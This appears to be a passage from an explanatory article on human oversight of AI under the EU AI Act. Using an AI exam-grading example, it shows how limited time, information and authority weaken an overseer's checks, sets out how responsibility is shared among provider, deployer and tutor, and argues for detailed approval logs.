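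Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. By October 2026, the only such standard available was on quality management, so designers still have little official guidance on how to show that oversight works.

Suppose a university gives one tutor 82 answers to check in 20 minutes, as in the workshops, but adds a working "change grade" button. If a careful check takes a minute, the tutor can check 20 answers. If errors are spread evenly, the tutor would catch at most about 24% of them. If a filter could put half of the errors among those 20 answers, the limit would rise to 50%. The button is the same in both cases, so having one is little evidence that the oversight is effective.

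Overseers can also lack authority. If every changed grade needs a professor's approval and a written report, the tutor can technically override the AI but has good reasons not to. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The requirement doesn't mention time, but a person with 15 seconds per case hardly has the support they need.

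### Who answers for an uninformed approval

If the tutor approves the whole batch and a student wrongly fails, responsibility depends partly on why the tutor missed the error:

- The provider may have failed in its duty if it knew that the AI graded unusual answers badly and gave overseers no way to find this out.
- The university may have failed if the provider's instructions called for a minute per answer and it allowed 15 seconds.
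- If the tutor had the time, information and authority but approved the batch unread, the tutor may have to answer to the university under its own rules.

More than one of these can be true at once. Article 14 and the staffing duty in Article 26 apply to organisations, not to the individual overseer, so an employee's click does not release the provider or the deployer from their duties. Other laws and contracts determine whether the student gets compensation or the tutor faces discipline.

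In practice, the person who approves or overrides an AI's output may still get the blame. Mitchell and colleagues argue that responsibility for oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who are told in the product to double-check the output but aren't given the means to do it well. Participants in the grading workshops were divided about responsibility. One felt safer because they could share it with the AI, while another insisted that someone had to be responsible for the grades and "we can't say it is the AI".

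Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from approving the output, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. The first recommendation is hard to follow with personal agents, because the user who approves an action usually wants the task finished. An employer can still assign someone else to review the most serious actions.

Deciding who was at fault also requires a log with more than a name and a time. The log should show what information was on the screen, which options the person had, how many other cases they had to review, and whether they opened the evidence. Without these details, an approval from someone who could not have seen the problem looks the same as one from someone who ignored it.
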